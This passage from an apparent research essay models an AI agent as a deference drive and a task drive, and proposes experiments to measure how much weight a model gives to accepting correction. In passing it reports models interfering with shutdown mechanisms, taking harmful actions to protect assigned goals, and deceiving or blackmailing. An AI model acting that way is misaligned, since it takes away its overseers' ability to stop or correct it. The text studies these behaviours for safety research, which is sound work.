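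If an agent is ordered to stop and can only comply or defy, pooling cannot help both D and T. It can help both if the agent has a third option, such as saving its work and then stopping. Suppose D gives this option 90 per cent, complying at once 9 per cent and defying 1 per cent, while T gives them 90, 1 and 9 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives the third option 93.75 per cent, and each drive's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. But if each drive gave the third option only 50 per cent and its own preferred alternative 49 per cent, pooling would lower the expected utility of both (own arithmetic). In this model, a compromise helps only if both drives already favour it strongly.

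Lee and colleagues also prove that averaging the probabilities directly, instead of multiplying powers of them, can never benefit some subagents without harming others. In another theorem, they show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. This makes the model hard to test, because a researcher could describe a language model as a pool of D and T even if it contained nothing like either of them.

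The paper's best-known application is to the "Waluigi effect", in which a model trained to play a benevolent character reportedly becomes easier to push into playing the opposite character. Lee and colleagues prove that if someone raises the weight of a benevolent component while overall behaviour stays nearly the same, the weight of some opposed component must also rise. By the same result, developers who strengthened D but allowed little change in behaviour would also strengthen something that worked against it. This follows largely from the assumption that behaviour barely changes, since something must then cancel the effect of the added weight.

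This work is theoretical. Lee and colleagues cite cases of deception and blackmail by language models as motivation, but they do not measure subagents in any model. They say that the components need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personas. They show how drives of this kind would combine, but not that trained models contain them.

### Conflicts measured in language models

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) predict which of two conflicting values a language model will prioritize. They use the model's internal activity to calculate a number for each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, and then subtract one number from the other. They tested this on five models, including on pairs of values for which the method had seen no labelled examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. In one model, they also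 changed the internal activity directly, which moved the model's choices in the intended direction for all eight pairs they tried.

This is evidence of competition between values with a shared internal structure. It fits fixed weights better than bargaining, because each value's number carries over from one conflict to another. The evidence is still indirect, because predicting which value prevails does not show that each value is a drive with its own aims, and the study was not about deference.

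How researchers pose a conflict can also affect which drive a model appears to favor. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models show structured priorities, but that these depend on how the models are questioned. The study sets an assigned goal against the harm needed to preserve it, and poses this conflict in several forms, from a one-token answer to a long task with tools. A deference drive would also need to be tested in several forms, since an agent that says it would stop may not stop in the middle of a task.

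The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) ask a model to choose 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of human oversight, whose grade varies from 0 to 10. Another version replaces oversight with shutdown. Choosing 3 instead of 2 always gains one point, so researchers can see at what grade, if any, a model gives up that point. The design can reveal an aversion to oversight but not a drive towards it, because a model with such a drive would choose 3, as would a model driven only by points. Attaching the oversight to 1 instead would distinguish these two models.

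*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a small language model answer KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It warns that a KEEP answer does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. The same caution applies to an evaluation it describes, in which some advanced models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Their behaviour doesn't show whether a deference drive was outweighed or absent.

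None of these studies estimates the bargaining weight of a deference drive, and a brief literature search found no other study that does.

### What a measurement would vary

A useful test would change one quantity at a time, in cases where the models predict different results. Researchers would first need to measure T's utility scale, using choices that involve no corrections. If an agent is indifferent between one certain job and a 50% chance of another, the second job is worth twice as much to T. Researchers could then have the agent choose between accepting a correction and finishing a job of known value, in realistic work with tools.

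The table shows how each change should affect compliance if the earlier models are right. The Nash column assumes one binding agreement for the whole run, and the last column assumes that training fixed the starting weights.

| What researchers change | Fixed weights | Nash bargaining | Critch's rule, separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the value of every job by a large factor | Falls | No change | Falls |
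| Make a failure to decide more costly to T | No change | Rises | No change |
| Add quiet episodes in which people could have intervened | No change | No change | Falls if D expected more interventions |
| Add quiet episodes in which nobody could intervene | No change | No change | No change |

The first change has to apply to every job. If researchers raised only the value of the job under correction, compliance could decrease under Nash bargaining too, because T would give up a larger share of the whole run.

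The second change could yield an estimate of p. The earlier time-out rules either halted the job, as the human wanted, or let it through. A third rule would cancel the job but also leave the correction undone, satisfying neither drive. This is the deadlock considered earlier, in which the agent complies with probability p. If the rule also cancelled one routine job, the probability of compliance would be 2p, and with two routine jobs it would be 3p, up to a maximum of 1 (own arithmetic).

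With p = 0.1, researchers would be comparing compliance rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. They would need about 200 runs under each rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 20 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level (own arithmetic). As before, they should tell the agent that they chose the rule at random.

The last two changes test the effect of past predictions. If compliance fell equally after both kinds of quiet episode, the cause would more likely be habit, or an instruction losing influence as the record grows, than a shift of weight towards the better predictor. The amount of remaining work should stay the same, because any renegotiated bargain between the drives depends on it. Researchers could also tell some agents the true rate of intervention. If that removed the effect of quiet episodes, differing forecasts would be a more likely explanation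 than a gradual loss of interest in complying.
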